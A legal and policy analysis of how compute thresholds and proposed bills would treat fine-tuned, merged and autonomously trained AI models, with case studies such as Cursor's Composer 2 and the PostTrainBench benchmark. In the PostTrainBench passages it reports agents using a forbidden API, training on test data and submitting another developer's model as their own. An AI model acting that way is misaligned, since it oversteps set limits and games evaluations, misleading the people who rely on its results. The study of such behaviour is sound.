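Foley & Lardner's *California Dreamin SB 1047 AI Innovation* (2024) explains that under SB 1047, a copy of a covered model fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations remained a derivative of the original. Developers could not make a covered model or a derivative available if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so the original developer had to consider what others might do with its model. This duty is demanding for a company that publishes its weights, because it cannot supervise the people who download them.

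The bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting a model's weights by "exposing it to additional data", according to JD Supra's *Proposed California AI Law SB 1047*. Copies that received other kinds of post-training also counted as derivatives, and Foley & Lardner's summary gives no upper limit on compute for them. A company that improved a model by reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own attempts, might have argued that it had added no data, so its model was still a derivative of someone else's.

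### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, released a programming model called Composer 2. Users noticed references to Kimi, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor confirmed the connection after users pressed it, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot welcomed the use of Kimi K2.5 and said it was part of an authorised commercial partnership.

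The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two stages of work. Cursor first continued Kimi K2.5's pretraining on a mix of data dominated by code. It then applied reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks. The report gives no figure for the compute used in either stage. The known figure comes from Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, who said that about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from Kimi and the rest from Cursor's own training. The one-third test is then

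C(mod) / C(orig) = 0.75 / 0.25 = 3

which is nine times the ratio needed to make Cursor a provider. For Composer 2.5, which starts from the same Kimi checkpoint, Cursor puts its own share at 85%. That gives a ratio of about 5.7, or 17 times the threshold.

Robinson's figure is an unaudited public statement, and news outlets differ on what it covers. VentureBeat's *Cursor’s Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* also describes the quarter as a share of total compute. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) describes it as a share of pretraining. If The Decoder's description is correct, Cursor's pretraining alone would have used three times as much compute as Kimi's, and its reinforcement learning would have added more.

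A more serious doubt is what counts as training. For models below the systemic-risk class, the guidelines count only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". Reinforcement learning uses much of its compute to generate attempts, and it is unclear whether this qualifies. But regulators could exclude almost eight-ninths of Cursor's compute before the ratio fell to one-third, so the result would change only if Robinson's figure were badly wrong.

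Cursor could still argue that Composer 2 is not a general-purpose model, because it specialises in programming and the guidelines exclude models that can competently perform only narrow tasks, such as playing chess. This argument looks weak, because the guidelines treat code as text and Cursor's report describes the model answering questions and writing plans as well as editing files.

Test scores are a less certain measure of how far Cursor changed the model. On CursorBench, Cursor's own test, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test covering several programming languages, Composer 2 scored 73.7. Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1 on that test when Cursor ran it, but Moonshot reported a score of 73.0, which would reduce Composer 2's improvement to 0.7 points.

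The absolute numbers raise a further possibility. Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, gives 15.5 trillion training tokens for the Kimi K2 family, which implies

6 × 3.2 × 10¹⁰ × 1.55 × 10¹³ ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Build Fast with AI's *Cursor Composer 2.5 Review 2026* (2026), another company blog post, describes a chart from Cursor in which Kimi K2 and the later work on K2.5 each account for 7.5% of Composer 2.5's compute. If so, training Kimi K2.5 took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations in total. On both estimates, it falls below the 10²⁵ threshold above which the EU presumes systemic risk.

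Composer 2 might be above the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The guidelines require a developer who starts from existing weights to count the compute used to train them. If Kimi's training accounts for a quarter of Composer 2's total compute, that total is between 1.2 × 10²⁵ and 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. Cursor would then have turned a model outside the systemic-risk class into one inside it. But the lower estimate is too close to the threshold to be sure, particularly as the guidelines accept a 30% error in a provider's own estimate.

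| Rule | Compute that counts for the modifier | Line for the modifier | Composer 2, on these estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | The modification, compared with the original | One-third of the original's compute | Cursor is a provider if it places the model on the EU market |
| SB 53 | What the person has used or intends to use | Over 10²⁶ operations | Not covered |
| SB 1047, vetoed | The fine-tuning, if the original was a covered model | 3 × 10²⁵ operations and over $10 million | Not covered; Kimi K2.5 was too small |

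### When the original compute is undisclosed

Cursor could state a ratio because it had or could make an estimate of Kimi's compute. Most modifiers have less information. The AI Act requires providers to record their computational resources in technical documentation, which they give to the AI Office on request. According to the European Commission, the separate documentation for companies that build on a model covers its intended tasks, technical specifications and training data. Providers of open-source models below the systemic-risk class may be exempt from producing either document. The models that are easiest to modify may therefore have no official compute figure, and the fallback threshold for modifiers who cannot estimate one is the lowest in the guidelines. SB 1047's early duty to inform fine-tuners would have addressed this problem directly, at least for publishers within California's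 jurisdiction.

Errors in compute estimates can also change whether a modifier counts as a developer. A provider's estimate may differ from the true figure by up to 30% of the estimate. If a modifier used exactly one-third of the original compute, and the two estimates were off in opposite directions, the calculated ratio could be anywhere from 18% to 62%.

### Successive modifications

Suppose eight people modify a model in turn, each using slightly less than a third of the compute already in the version they received. Each step multiplies the total by almost 4/3, and

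(4/3)⁸ ≈ 10

so the last version contains almost ten times the compute of the first. If the original took 2 × 10²⁴ operations, the total passes the European systemic-risk presumption at the sixth step, yet nobody has met the criterion for becoming a provider.

The guidelines do not specify whether "the original model" means the version a modifier received or the one the first publisher trained. The second reading would keep the denominator fixed, so later modifiers would meet the criterion once their own contributions grew large enough. Different people's contributions would still count separately. The original publisher isn't responsible for the total either, because the guidelines count only work by the provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model's lifecycle. The Commission could invoke the broader standard of significant change, but it would have to decide which of the eight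 people caused the change.

The same problem can arise when one person modifies a model in stages, as in an autonomous training loop, where each round modifies the result of the last. If each round uses 1% of the original compute, the total passes one-third in round 34, but no single round does. Adding the rounds together seems the fairer reading, since otherwise anyone could avoid the rule by saving the model often. The guidelines add up compute this way for a provider's own development but have no equivalent sentence for modifiers.

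The discarded trials in a loop are harder to classify. Below the systemic-risk class, they seem not to count toward the model's compute, because they never updated the surviving version's weights. For a model being assessed for systemic risk, providers must generally include all compute that contributed to its capabilities. The European Commission exempts experiments that help only "through lessons learnt by humans". Read literally, this exemption doesn't cover a failed trial whose results an AI agent reads and uses to design a better one. Automating the research therefore raises the model's official compute even if the experiments are the same.

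### Merged and distilled models

Model merging combines the weights of two or more existing models, for instance by averaging them, and needs almost no training. If someone merges two models that each took 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, the merged model's cumulative compute under the guidelines is 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold for the systemic-risk presumption. Whether the person who merged them is its provider depends on what compute the modification "used". If only the merging counts, the compute is close to zero and the one-third test is not met. If the second model's training counts as part of the modification of the first, the ratio is 100% and the test is met. SB 53 has a similar difficulty, because the person merging the models uses hardly any computing power.

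In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the parent. The student can acquire much of the parent's ability without containing its weights. The guidelines exclude the compute that trained the parent but include the compute used to generate the student's training data if the data are not public, even for outputs that the developer discards. Data that someone else has already published add nothing. Generating the data usually adds little to the student's total. Running a parent with 32 billion active parameters takes about 6.4 × 10¹⁰ operations per token, so 10 billion tokens of training data add 6.4 × 10²⁰ operations. Training a parent of Kimi K2's size takes several thousand times as many.

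Orrick's account of what SB 53 counts towards a model's compute does not mention the compute used to train a teacher model either. When a developer fine-tunes a frontier model, California counts the frontier model's training compute towards the new model's total, but it does not do so when a developer trains a smaller student model on the frontier model's answers.

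## What an activity-based rule has to define

An activity-based rule avoids the question of who developed a model, but it has to describe the forbidden act. This is difficult because a court must be able to tell from evidence whether someone committed the act, and people must know beforehand what they may not do. For autonomous training, the description needs four elements: an AI system makes the decisions, the decisions concern the training of a model, no human approves between rounds, and the resulting model is more capable or takes over the next round. A legislator can word each element broadly or narrowly. The sample wordings that follow are illustrations and do not come from any bill.

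### Automated tuning and AI decisions

Developers automated parts of training long before language models could write code. A training run depends on hyperparameters, settings a person normally fixes in advance, such as how far each step may move the weights. In a hyperparameter search, the developer lists some values, and a program trains a model with each combination and keeps the best. Four step sizes, three batch sizes and three mixtures of data make 36 runs. The program can run them all overnight without human input, and the best model will usually beat the one the developer's first guess would have produced.

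The first element could be worded as "an automated system selects how to train a model", but that would cover this search and much of ordinary machine learning. A narrower wording is "an AI model decides on changes to the training process that no person specified in advance". This would exclude the search, because the developer specified all 36 combinations in advance. It would still cover Autoresearch, because Karpathy's agent is allowed to rewrite the training code.

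*‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some critics thought Karpathy's autoresearch had merely rediscovered part of AutoML, the automated searches that Google, Microsoft and others have used for years. AutoML programs can choose data, design a model's architecture and tune its settings, but they tend to pick the next trial by random variation or an evolutionary algorithm. Karpathy replied that his agent writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and has access to the internet. The narrower wording relies on much the same difference.

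When the list is very long, it is less clear whether a person specified everything on it in advance. A program that searches over architectures might have ten options for each of twelve layers, which gives 10¹² possible designs. A person wrote the options, but nobody has looked at more than a few of the designs. A court could still treat the designs as specified in advance, because a person fixed the rule that generates them. A harder case arises when a defendant gives an agent a long written menu of permitted changes and says that the agent kept to it. The court could check that claim only with a record of what the agent changed.

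Either wording must also cover training in which a person sets the goal, as the home researcher does and as someone does in every documented system.

### What counts as training

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that improves itself without training a model. It starts with one coding agent, a Python program built around a language model whose weights stay frozen. In each iteration, the system picks an agent, which reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The new agent then takes a programming test. If it can still edit code, it joins an archive. The system picks later agents to modify from this archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants.

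After 80 iterations over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test built from real software repositories, up from 20% for the first agent. The new features included a more precise editing tool and a procedure for making several attempts and choosing the best. Progress tapered off early in a comparison run where the original agent made all the modifications, so much of the gain came from letting each improved agent make the next round of modifications.

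If the rule's second element reads "changes the parameters of a model by training it", the Darwin Gödel Machine is legal. If it reads "develops or improves an AI system", the rule covers the Darwin Gödel Machine, but it also covers any programmer who asks a coding agent to tidy up its own instructions. Some agents routinely modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that *Live-SWE-Agent* rewrites its own tools while working on a task. The designers of the Darwin Gödel Machine did not let it change its archive of earlier agents or the way it chooses which of them to modify next. Other systems have fewer limits. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves.

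The argument for the narrower wording is that a frozen model limits how far such a system can improve. Zhang and colleagues accept that this is true of their own system. But their agent improved a lot before reaching that limit, and its design also worked with other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 59.5% of the tasks with the evolved design, against 19.0% with the original one. Someone could therefore legally evolve a design and later use it with a different model to run training. Zhang and colleagues say that their framework could let agents rewrite their own training scripts, and that they left this out because training a model takes so much computation.

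Even the narrower wording covers an agent that trains a spam filter or a speech recogniser. Limiting the rule to language models would exclude those, but would still include the very small language model that autoresearch trains.

### Approval between rounds

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI agents perform post-training, the stage that turns a model that only continues text into a useful assistant. Each agent received a base model and had ten hours to improve its score on one test, using internet access and a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre graphics processor. The four base models, all open-weight with between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, were two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B and Google's Gemma-3-4B. The seven tests covered mathematics, science, programming, function calling (turning a request into a correct command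 for another program), writing and health advice. The agents had no starter code or training data and worked without human help.

Whether a human approved anything "between rounds" depends on what counts as a round. The agents often wrote several versions of their training script in one session, and in some cases ten. An agent went through many rounds without approval if a round is one training run, but a person started every round if it is a whole session. A statute could settle this by defining a round as any training run whose design depends on the results of an earlier run. The home researcher's 40 trials in a night would then be 40 rounds.

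Requiring approval for each individual decision would make approval meaningless. In *RSI-Prime*, Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) collected 350 sessions in which agents trained models and broke them down into 90,738 decisions, or about 260 per session. About 38% of the decisions concerned evaluation and diagnosis, and 27% concerned data preparation. A person who had to approve every decision in a ten-hour session would face one roughly every two minutes.

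The third element could read "without a person approving each training run before it begins". That is easy to check but also easy to evade, since a researcher can approve 40 runs without reading anything. The alternative, "without meaningful human control", would cover that researcher, but it leaves people who are trying to comply unsure whether they do. Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in sandboxes, sealed environments that limit what a program can reach, and monitored scores and code changes, but they did not approve each modification. If their system had trained models, it would have fallen under the first wording, and whether it fell under the second would be open to dispute. A clearer version of the second might require the approving person to have seen the latest test results and the proposed change.

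Agents do not reliably wait for permission, so the law also has to address what the person knew. Rank and colleagues had forbidden agents to use OpenAI's programming interface to generate training data. About two and a half hours into one session, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted this restriction. At about seven hours, with its models still producing garbled text, it used the interface to generate data anyway, probably because the restriction was no longer in the text it could read. Similarly, the home researcher might tell her agent to stop after every round and find in the morning that it had completed 20. She is innocent if the offence requires her to act knowingly, but so is someone who gives that instruction every evening and never checks, unless the offence also covers recklessness.

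### A more capable model or a successor

The fourth element could naturally be worded to require either that the process "produces a model more capable than the one it began with" or that the new model "makes the decisions in a further round". The two wordings cover quite different systems.

A rule that depends on a model's capability has to define how capability is tested, because the choice of test can decide whether the rule was broken. In one PostTrainBench session, an agent trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on function calling, while Google's own assistant version of the model scored 67%. Rank and colleagues caution that ten hours of training for one test produces a narrower model. The agent's model would count as more capable than Google's under a law that accepts a single test, but could count as less capable if the law considers several.

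A higher score may also reflect no new ability. The base models in PostTrainBench scored 7.5%, but their score rose to 18.1% without any training when the prompt included a few worked examples, largely because they had been answering in the wrong format. An automated judge also flagged 23 cases of contamination, in which agents had trained models on test questions or data derived from them. Claude Opus 4.6, the agent with the highest score, accounted for 12 of these cases in 84 runs. In another case, Kimi K2.5 gave up on its own training and submitted Alibaba's finished model instead. A defendant could therefore argue, perhaps truthfully, that her model had only learned the test answers and was no better than before.

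Zheng and colleagues use a ratio that a legislator could borrow. They kept a session only if

g = (s(post) − s(base)) / (s(instruct) − s(base)) > 0.5

where s(post) is the score of the model that the agent trained, s(base) that of the base model, and s(instruct) that of the assistant that the original developer made from it. A result above 0.5 means that the agent closed more than half of the gap between the two. The ratio sets a minimum size for the improvement and adjusts for the difficulty of the test. It fails for anyone who starts from a finished assistant, as the home researcher probably would, because s(base) and s(instruct) are then the same and the denominator is zero.

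The succession wording does not require a test score. It excludes PostTrainBench and autoresearch, where frontier models train much smaller ones. It includes the home researcher, whose agent runs on the model it trains. She could try to avoid the rule by installing the new model herself each morning, so the wording would have to cover successors that a person installs as well as those that take over automatically.

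An experiment by Zheng and colleagues comes close to this element in another way. They fine-tuned GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, on records of successful training sessions. This made it better at training models, raising its score on a newer version of PostTrainBench, with Qwen3-4B as the only base model, from 36.56 to 48.24. People designed and ran the fine-tuning, but GLM-5.3 itself judged which decisions in the records were good enough to learn from. If the improved model had planned and run the next round of fine-tuning on itself without approval, the process would have been an autonomous training loop.

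A succession test does not take into account how well the successor performs. *AutoTrainess* (2026), which presents software that helps agents run training, tried smaller agent models such as Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (35 billion parameters) and found that they performed poorly. The owner of a model small enough to train at home could therefore commit the offence by letting it take over the next round, even if it achieved nothing.

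The table uses the narrower wording for each of the first two elements, the formal wording for the third, and both versions of the fourth.

| System | AI model makes unlisted changes | Training changes a model's weights | No approval of each run | Result is more capable | Result takes over the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameter search | No | Yes | Yes | Usually | No |
| Autoresearch | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, on its one measure | No |
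| PostTrainBench | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often, on the target test | No |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, at programming | Yes |
| Home researcher's loop | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the score is sound | Yes |

If the fourth element is succession, the rule would cover the home researcher but none of the documented systems. If it is capability, the rule would also cover a university benchmark and a free tool that thousands of people could run on one graphics processor. Neither version covers hyperparameter search, but only because the first element excludes it. If a legislator used the broad wording for the first element and capability for the fourth, ordinary automated tuning would be illegal.

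### How much a small loop can achieve

In results Rank and colleagues published in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average score of the four base models from 7.5% to 23.2%. The developers' own assistants averaged 51.1%, so the agent closed 36% of the gap. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released about six months earlier, reached only 9.9%. The sessions were cheap. In one of them, Claude Opus 4.5 took Gemma-3-4B from 0% to 37.3% on a programming test in a little over nine hours, for $4.62 in model fees and at most about $30 for the processor. The average score of Opus 4.5 levelled off after about five hours.

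Agents have improved a good deal since March. On the newer version of the benchmark, again with Qwen3-4B as the base, Zheng and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.1 reached 53.68, closing 83% of the gap between the base model (15.49) and Alibaba's assistant (61.23). The comparison with March is loose because the newer version drops function calling and the later figure covers only one base model. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports scores for the same base model on seven tests, on which GPT-5.6 Sol closed 79% of the gap.

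Open-weight agents are not far behind. In *TrainExplorer*'s comparison, an agent system running on the open-weight model GLM-5.2 closed 63% of the gap when working with Qwen3-4B, but only 44% with SmolLM3-3B. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, GLM-5.3 closed 46% before they fine-tuned it and 72% afterwards, although their training records included some material related to one of the six tests. The open-weight agents had done much worse in March, when GLM 4.7 ended with a score of 7.5%, the same as the base models' starting score.

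These percentages overstate what the home researcher could expect. Someone who wants a good small model can download Alibaba's assistant instead of training a model to match it, so her loop has to produce something better. The models that Fable 5.1 trained beat that assistant at programming, by 81.1 to 77.4, and at writing, but scored 25.3 to its 53.3 in competition mathematics. Her agent also has to run on the same home graphics card that does the training, whereas the closed agents in these tests ran on their companies' servers and had an H100 free for training.

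Karpathy's results also suggest modest gains. Kahn reports that his agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Together, they sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%. Seven successive gains of that size would roughly double the speed (1.11⁷ ≈ 2.1), but the experiment covers only one. Improvements found on one machine may not suit another, because each trial lasts five minutes and a faster processor gets through more training in that time. For small machines, a copy of the project's guide on GitHub suggests lowering the model's default depth from 8 to 4, so a home user would be searching for improvements to an even smaller model.

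All of these systems work towards a score that a program can calculate. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, describe PostTrainBench, autoresearch and the Darwin Gödel Machine this way and test agents on a harder task. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, they gave Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 in model credits, further credits for graphics processors and full internet access. The agent had to write a paper good enough for the conference, and researchers who had written the original papers reviewed the results.

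They rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had managed all the engineering, including repairing broken computing environments, running hundreds of experiments and producing complete documents. Their judgment was much weaker. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas after quick tests on small datasets, and both finished with more than half of their model credits unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats but kept the same research design. GPT-5.6 Sol, run on one of the two questions with OpenAI's own agent software, failed in much the same ways.

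Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with stronger models. They also note that nobody knows how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research and how much on steadily raising known scores. If it is mostly raising scores, their result is not very reassuring. The result is more informative about a home loop, because such a loop gets stuck when the score stops rising and the agent has to think of a different approach. Rank and colleagues also saw signs of this weakness. Every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and concentrated on refining the data and settings.

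The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues also shows why a rule needs the fourth element. In one of the two projects, the agent fine-tuned models to study how their personas change, without anyone approving each run. A rule with only the first three elements would forbid this, even though the project produced a rejected paper and was not meant to make any model more capable or have it do further research.

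### Smallpox and the 85% test

American law already forbids some acts regardless of where the material came from. 18 U.S.C. 175c makes it a crime for anyone to knowingly produce, engineer, synthesise, acquire, possess, import or use variola virus, which causes smallpox. A U.S. Department of Justice opinion sets out the offence and its one exemption, for conduct by or under the authority of the Secretary of Health and Human Services. The offence would cover someone who assembled the virus from purchased DNA fragments as well as someone who took it from a foreign laboratory.

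The statute also covers modified copies, so a person cannot escape it by editing a few genes. Its definition, in the official text at GovInfo, includes any derivative of the variola major virus with "more than 85 percent of the gene sequence" of variola major or variola minor, the two forms of the virus.

Similarity alone is not enough, however. Cowpox and vaccinia, the virus in traditional smallpox vaccines, are natural relatives of variola, but the Justice Department advised that the definition does not cover them. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Scope of the Definition of “Variola Virus”*, the definition is limited to viruses that cause smallpox and those that people have made from variola major or its components. A derivative must therefore both descend from variola major and resemble variola. The same caution would make sense for AI models, because two models trained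 on much the same internet text may give similar answers even though neither descends from the other.

An 85% test for models would first need something to count. At each position in a gene sequence, two viruses either match or differ. Weights are numbers, and ordinary fine-tuning moves nearly all of them slightly, so a count of identical weights could find almost no match between a model and its parent. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, has the opposite result. It freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a typical setting adds

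2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072

new numbers to 16.8 million unchanged ones, so more than 99% of the combined weights match the parent's until someone merges the two sets. Both methods are common. In PostTrainBench, GPT-5.3 Codex used LoRA for practically every task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro chose full fine-tuning about two-thirds of the time. A measure of distance between weights would handle both methods better than a count of matches.

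Even a perfect measure would show only which model descends from which. The variola statute forbids an object and nearly everything a person might do with it, and a laboratory can identify the object without knowing who made it or how. Autonomous training leaves no such object behind, because the home researcher might have ended up with exactly the same weights if she had approved every round, and possessing them would be harmless. The prosecution would therefore have to prove how the training took place.

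Other parts of the statute would transfer more easily. Applying the rule to "any person" removes the need to set revenue or compute thresholds or define who counts as a developer. The requirement to act knowingly protects people whose agents exceed their instructions. A government department could authorise research such as PostTrainBench, as the Secretary of Health and Human Services can authorise work with variola. The penalties would be harder to transfer. They start at 25 years in prison, rise to at least 30 for using the virus or threatening to use it, and are life if someone dies. A legislator would struggle to justify anything comparable for fine-tuning, because it has many ordinary uses, while variola has almost none, and because home loops currently achieve little.

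### Chemical weapons and the purpose test

Toxic chemicals are a closer parallel because industry uses them widely. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers them whatever their origin or method of production. According to the OPCW, which implements the treaty, chemical weapons include all toxic chemicals and their precursors except those intended for permitted purposes, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". A factory may therefore hold tonnes of a toxic substance to make plastics, but even a small amount of the same substance is a chemical weapon if someone keeps it to poison people.

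The treaty places its obligations on states, which must ensure that people use toxic chemicals only for permitted purposes. The OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* notes that lone individuals could produce such weapons, even in domestic settings. Tighter limits apply to Schedule 1, a list of substances with few uses outside weapons, such as nerve agents. A country must declare any site that makes more than 100 grams of them a year, and may hold no more than one tonne. Under guidelines from the OPCW (2019), a chemical's close structural relation to a listed one can count in favour of adding it.

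A model's structural similarity to another model is a poor guide to how dangerous it is, because small changes to the weights can greatly change what a model does. In the session that raised Gemma-3-4B's programming score from 0% to 37.3%, the agent used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights.

A purpose test for training might forbid autonomous loops "except for a permitted purpose, and with a model and an amount of computation consistent with that purpose". The home researcher wants help with programming problems, and any list of permitted purposes would surely include that aim and those of nearly everyone else who runs such a loop. Intention is a reasonable guide to danger with toxic chemicals, because the main fear is deliberate release. With autonomous training, the fear is largely that a successor will behave in ways nobody intended, which good intentions do not prevent.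 Zhang and colleagues warn that if a system's tests do not measure safety, repeated self-improvement could amplify a fault from one generation to the next.

The limit on types and quantities is more useful because a court can check it without determining anyone's intent. A full evaluation of one agent in PostTrainBench pairs four models with seven tests, at up to ten hours each, so it takes at most 280 hours on one H100. That fits the purpose of measuring what agents can do. Running a thousand H100s for a month would use 720,000 hours, which would be hard to justify as measurement. But what an hour of training can achieve changes over time, unlike the deadliness of a gram of nerve agent. Between March and November 2026, the share of the gap that the best agent closed in PostTrainBench roughly doubled, even allowing for changes to the test, while the limit for each session remained ten hours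 on one H100.

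## Bills and proposals that forbid or delay the activity

The American drafts from autumn 2026 on AI building AI, none of which is law, mostly forbid a kind of system, whereas the sample wordings above forbid a way of training one. A prosecutor would have to prove what the system can do, but not that nobody approved the training runs. A person who never trained anything could break the law by keeping a copy of the system.

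### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced this bill on September 3, 2026, and introduced it on September 23. It would permanently ban superintelligence, ban any system that shows certain warning signs, and pause work on the largest models until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence has rules for them. The Los Angeles Times, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), considered it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, but Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reported afterwards that the Senate and House versions, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, were still in committee. If they don't pass before this Congress ends in early January, they will lapse and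 the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Their later press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, uses a stricter definition, under which AI must exceed human performance across most domains. A system that equals a competent office worker at many tasks might meet only the summary's definition.

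The summary also includes any system that someone can "easily" modify to reach that level. An open-weight model could therefore be illegal because of capabilities that someone other than its publisher could bring out by fine-tuning it. PostTrainBench showed that fine-tuning can bring out a lot for very little money.

#### Traits that could lead to superintelligence

The part of the bill closest to autonomous training concerns what it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Del Schlangen reports in the libertarian magazine Reason (November 2026) that the bill lists six characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists an AI system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons,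 to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

According to Reason, no person may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of these traits. The ban on possession covers anyone who downloads such a model, and the ban on funding could cover an investor or a donor to an open-source project. The ban on deployment covers use inside a company, which the Obernolte–Trahan draft leaves out of its definition of deployment.

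Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. However, the bill uses the term only once and does not define it. The trait it lists is the capacity to automate AI research, whether or not anyone uses that capacity. Suppose one company lets a highly capable model train its own successor every night, and another uses a copy of the same model to answer customers' letters. If the model has that capacity, both companies are in breach.

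A language model's capacity to train another model also depends on agent software. The model can do this only when the software lets it run programs, and better software can greatly improve its results without any change to the weights, as the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments showed. If a court judged models by what they can do with the best software available, a legal model could become illegal when someone published a better agent. Judging each system as its owner had set it up would let the owner comply by deleting the agent software and download it again later.

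#### A threshold on the model

The pause would apply to advanced AI, which Landes describes as systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. It would last until the federal safety and review process is working. After that, developers would have to submit plans to the department before they begin and get its final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call.

The EU AI Act uses the same threshold, but to help decide which providers have heavier duties. A prohibition with this threshold can affect people who do almost no computation themselves, if it counts all the training that went into the system and not only what one person used. For example, someone might fine-tune an open-weight model at home with 10¹⁸ operations, a ten-millionth of the threshold, after the publisher had trained it with 2 × 10²⁵, twice the threshold.

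Whether a pause on development applies to someone fine-tuning a finished model depends on whether "development" includes modifying one. If it does, everyone who fine-tunes a model of the size covered has to stop, including hobbyists and students. If it doesn't, a company can keep improving its existing models through reinforcement learning during the pause. A drafter who wants to stop the company but not the student needs a separate threshold for modifications, such as the European one-third rule or the 3 × 10²⁵ operations in SB 1047.

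Counting the total can also make a project that starts legally become illegal partway through, as it would have done with Cursor's Composer 2. On the estimates given earlier, Cursor started from a model below 10²⁵ operations and finished with one above it. Cursor would have had to stop on reaching that figure, and it could have known when that was only if it knew how much compute Moonshot had used.

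#### Recklessness and penalties

Reason magazine reports that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A person who keeps a copy of a model after reading that it is good at training other models might be reckless about the first precursor trait, but someone who uses the same model to translate recipes probably isn't if they have never heard of that ability.

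Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The variola statute has a higher minimum of 25 years, but its offence requires knowledge. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. This penalty would frighten an American developer but have little effect on a foreign publisher with no American charter. If an open-weight model came from abroad, its American users would therefore be the people most exposed to punishment.

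The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from AI systems and the destruction of any superintelligence. Both are feasible when one company holds the only copies. Once thousands of people have downloaded the weights, the department could order the publisher to retrain its own copy, but the downloaded copies would keep the capability.

### The Human Control Over AI Act

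Representative Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would prohibit certain model behavior, whereas Sanders and Casar's precursor clause prohibits certain capabilities. When Stan described the bill on September 29, 2026, Khanna had not introduced it, and its contents were known from a summary he had given to CNBC. The bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves and models that, "on their own", rewrite their core objectives or the controls people use to contain them and shut them down. Both bans would last until the government sets up safeguards and a new agency approves the activity.

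This wording would allow a model that could train its successor as long as it never did, so people could keep downloaded models and use them for other work. The phrase "on their own" is ambiguous. If it means without a human-chosen goal, the ban would cover no documented system, because a person chose the goal in every one, including Karpathy's autoresearch. If it means without human approval of each round, the ban would cover any autonomous training loop.

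The clause on core objectives might cover some loops for a different reason. An agent that designs a successor's reinforcement learning decides which answers earn a reward, and so influences the successor's aims. Whether this changes the agent's "own" objectives depends on whether the law treats the two as the same model.

Most of the bill's other provisions bind developers. The new agency would focus on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, license model training and deployment, and regulate the advanced chips the laboratories use. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory and report directly to the agency. Employees who disabled safeguards, logging, containment or kill switches would face criminal penalties, as would people who knowingly deployed an unauthorised system. Companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model.

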